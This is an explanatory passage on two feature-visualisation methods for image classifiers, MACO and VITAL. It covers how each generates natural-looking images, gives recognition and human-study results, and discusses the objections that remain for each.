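*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* presents a method meant to produce natural-looking images from large networks without a generator. It addresses a weakness of the 2017 recipe, which only slows the growth of fine waves. The researchers made 2017-style images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, and these contained far more fine waves than photographs do. The older networks LeNet and VGG didn't have this problem.

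A wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO, the paper's method, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only for the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ))))], where r is the average of |F(x)| over the photographs

F is the Fourier transform of an image x, and F⁻¹ reverses it. r lists the magnitudes, φ lists the phases, and e^(iφ) is the standard way to write a wave's shift. τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. MACO uses only two kinds. It adds slight noise, and it enlarges a random crop that covers 25% of the image on average. MACO needs no penalty for fine patterns, because they can't become stronger than in an average photograph.

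This choice drew on psychological experiments, which had found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. A row of four pixels shows how much the phases alone can change an image. Written as departures from mid-grey, the rows (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, −2) contain exactly the same amount of every wave, but the first is a single bright spot and the second is a bright row with one dark pixel. Natural magnitudes therefore exclude some kinds of noise, but the image can still look unnatural.

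The researchers tested MACO on two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and on a convolutional network, ResNetV2, with 500 class images for each. They measured how close the images' activations were to those of photographs, either in the same network or in others, and MACO did better than the 2017 method on every network. They also tested whether six other classifiers recognised the intended class.

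| Network that the images came from | MACO: share recognised | 2017 method: share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

This test is useful because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network is less likely to work on six others. It also favours features that different classifiers share, so an image that correctly showed a quirk of FlexiViT would score lower.

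The covering experiment described earlier used 174 participants and 19 classes. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high with MACO's images as with 2017-style images, or 1.5 times when the display faded out the areas that had mattered little to the search. The 2017-style images didn't help significantly more than no images. Participants found the transformer harder to predict than ResNet50 or VGG16, whichever images they saw.

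In a pilot that followed the 2021 design more closely, people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time, because one patch often covered only background. In the main study, the researchers instead placed the second patch over another object or a different part of the same one. This change makes the result better evidence that people learned something about causes, at least for output units, which stand for familiar kinds of object.

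The more natural images activated the units less. On FlexiViT, the class score was 5.1 with the full method and 11.7 without the random crops, noise and fading. The MACO paper also says that an informative image may sometimes have to look unnatural. For example, if a network relies on an unusually strong fine grid, fixed magnitudes would keep the grid from appearing at full strength.

### Matching the activations of photographs

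*VITAL* presents a method of the same name that looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For an output unit, the references are 50 random training images of the class. For a channel inside the network, they are the 50 patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

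The method compares distributions by sorting. Suppose a channel gives the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the new image, and 2, 8 and 4 at three positions of a photograph. The largest value of the new image gets the photograph's largest value as its target, and so on down the order:

```
new image    5   1   3
target       8   2   4
difference   3   1   1
```

The mean of the squared differences is (9 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7, and the search changes the pixels to reduce it. With 50 photographs, the program first averages their sorted lists. An image that repeats a dog's eye thirty times gives the eye channel too many high values, so the search removes most of the eyes.

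Matching every activation would also copy the lawn behind the dog. For channels inside the network, the method therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each activation contributes to the chosen channel, then multiplies the activation by that estimate. If grass activates some earlier channels but contributes nothing to a beak detector, it doesn't affect the comparison.

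The same weighting shows that realism can hide which features the network uses. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the unweighted image shows more of the mushroom and is easier for people to recognise. With the weighting, only the cap and the colour of its spore print remain, apparently because the network relies on these, so the weighted image is probably closer to what the network uses.

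The researchers tested VITAL on five networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often CLIP, a model that scores how well phrases match images, picked the right class out of 1,000.

| Network | Photographs | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69% | 7% | 13% | 67% |
| DenseNet121 | 71% | 5% | 9% | 59% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66% | 3% | 7% | 64% |
| ViT-L-16 | 65% | 2% | 4% | 68% |
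| ViT-L-32 | 66% | 10% | 18% | 56% |

The size of VITAL's lead depends partly on how the VITAL researchers ran the other methods. In their tests, ResNet50 itself recognised only 29% of the MACO images made for it. In the MACO paper, six other classifiers recognised 82% or more of the images made for a similar network. The VITAL researchers also made their Fourier images with MACO's crops and noise instead of the 2017 transformations.

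A good score with CLIP is also better evidence about the image than about the network. VITAL starts with photographs of the class, and with only five of them, CLIP still recognised 58% of the ResNet50 images. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs. This suggests the images are very typical of their class, which could be true even if the network relied on only one detail of the class.

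For 90 channels in ResNet50, the researchers compared the images' activations with those of the top 50 photographs. An image made by VITAL activated its channel more strongly than one of these photographs about 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. It is odd that methods designed to maximise activation should often produce weaker activations than photographs, when 2017-style images for GoogLeNet produced much stronger ones. The settings may again be part of the reason.

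In one study, 58 people rated how well an image fitted a class name, rated how well an image for a channel fitted the photographs that activate it, and described an image in their own words. VITAL's images did best on all three tasks. VITAL models its images on strongly activating photographs, so its advantage on the second task is partly built in. The free descriptions are better evidence, because participants saw no label or photograph. A program compared each description with the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. But this task covered only classes. People had little confidence in the images for ResNet50's inner channels, which matter most for feature visualisation.

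Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so VITAL's images can have the right parts in the wrong arrangement. Its image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure, and complex scenes such as an ambulance were hard for people to interpret. For ViT-L-32, the scorpion and the water snake were not clearly recognisable.

### Which objections remain

Feature visualisation has been criticised for producing only noise and repeated fragments on networks newer than GoogLeNet. MACO and VITAL largely overcome this problem without a generator. However, VITAL relies heavily on photographs, which raises the question of where the details in its images come from, though less seriously than a generator does.

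They do less to address the layer-by-layer check. The MACO paper cites Geirhos and colleagues but doesn't run their check. It mostly compares the finished image, or the class that a network assigns to it, with photographs, whereas the largest differences in the check appeared well before the end of the network. VITAL should do better in the layers it matches, since it optimises for similar activations there. A fairer test would use layers left out of the matching and compare which channels are active together, because VITAL sorts each channel separately and so doesn't control this.

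The mathematical objection applies fully to MACO, because its images are still maxima, though within a smaller set. VITAL's images are not maxima, so the proofs don't cover them directly. But VITAL's image for a channel summarises the patches that activate it most, and the narrow and broad fur detectors could share the same 50 patches. *VITAL* also describes making separate images for clusters of such patches, which can reveal several meanings, but only among strong responses. The method could also use reference patches from the middle of the activation range. These would give an image of what activates a channel moderately, and those images should differ for the two fur detectors.
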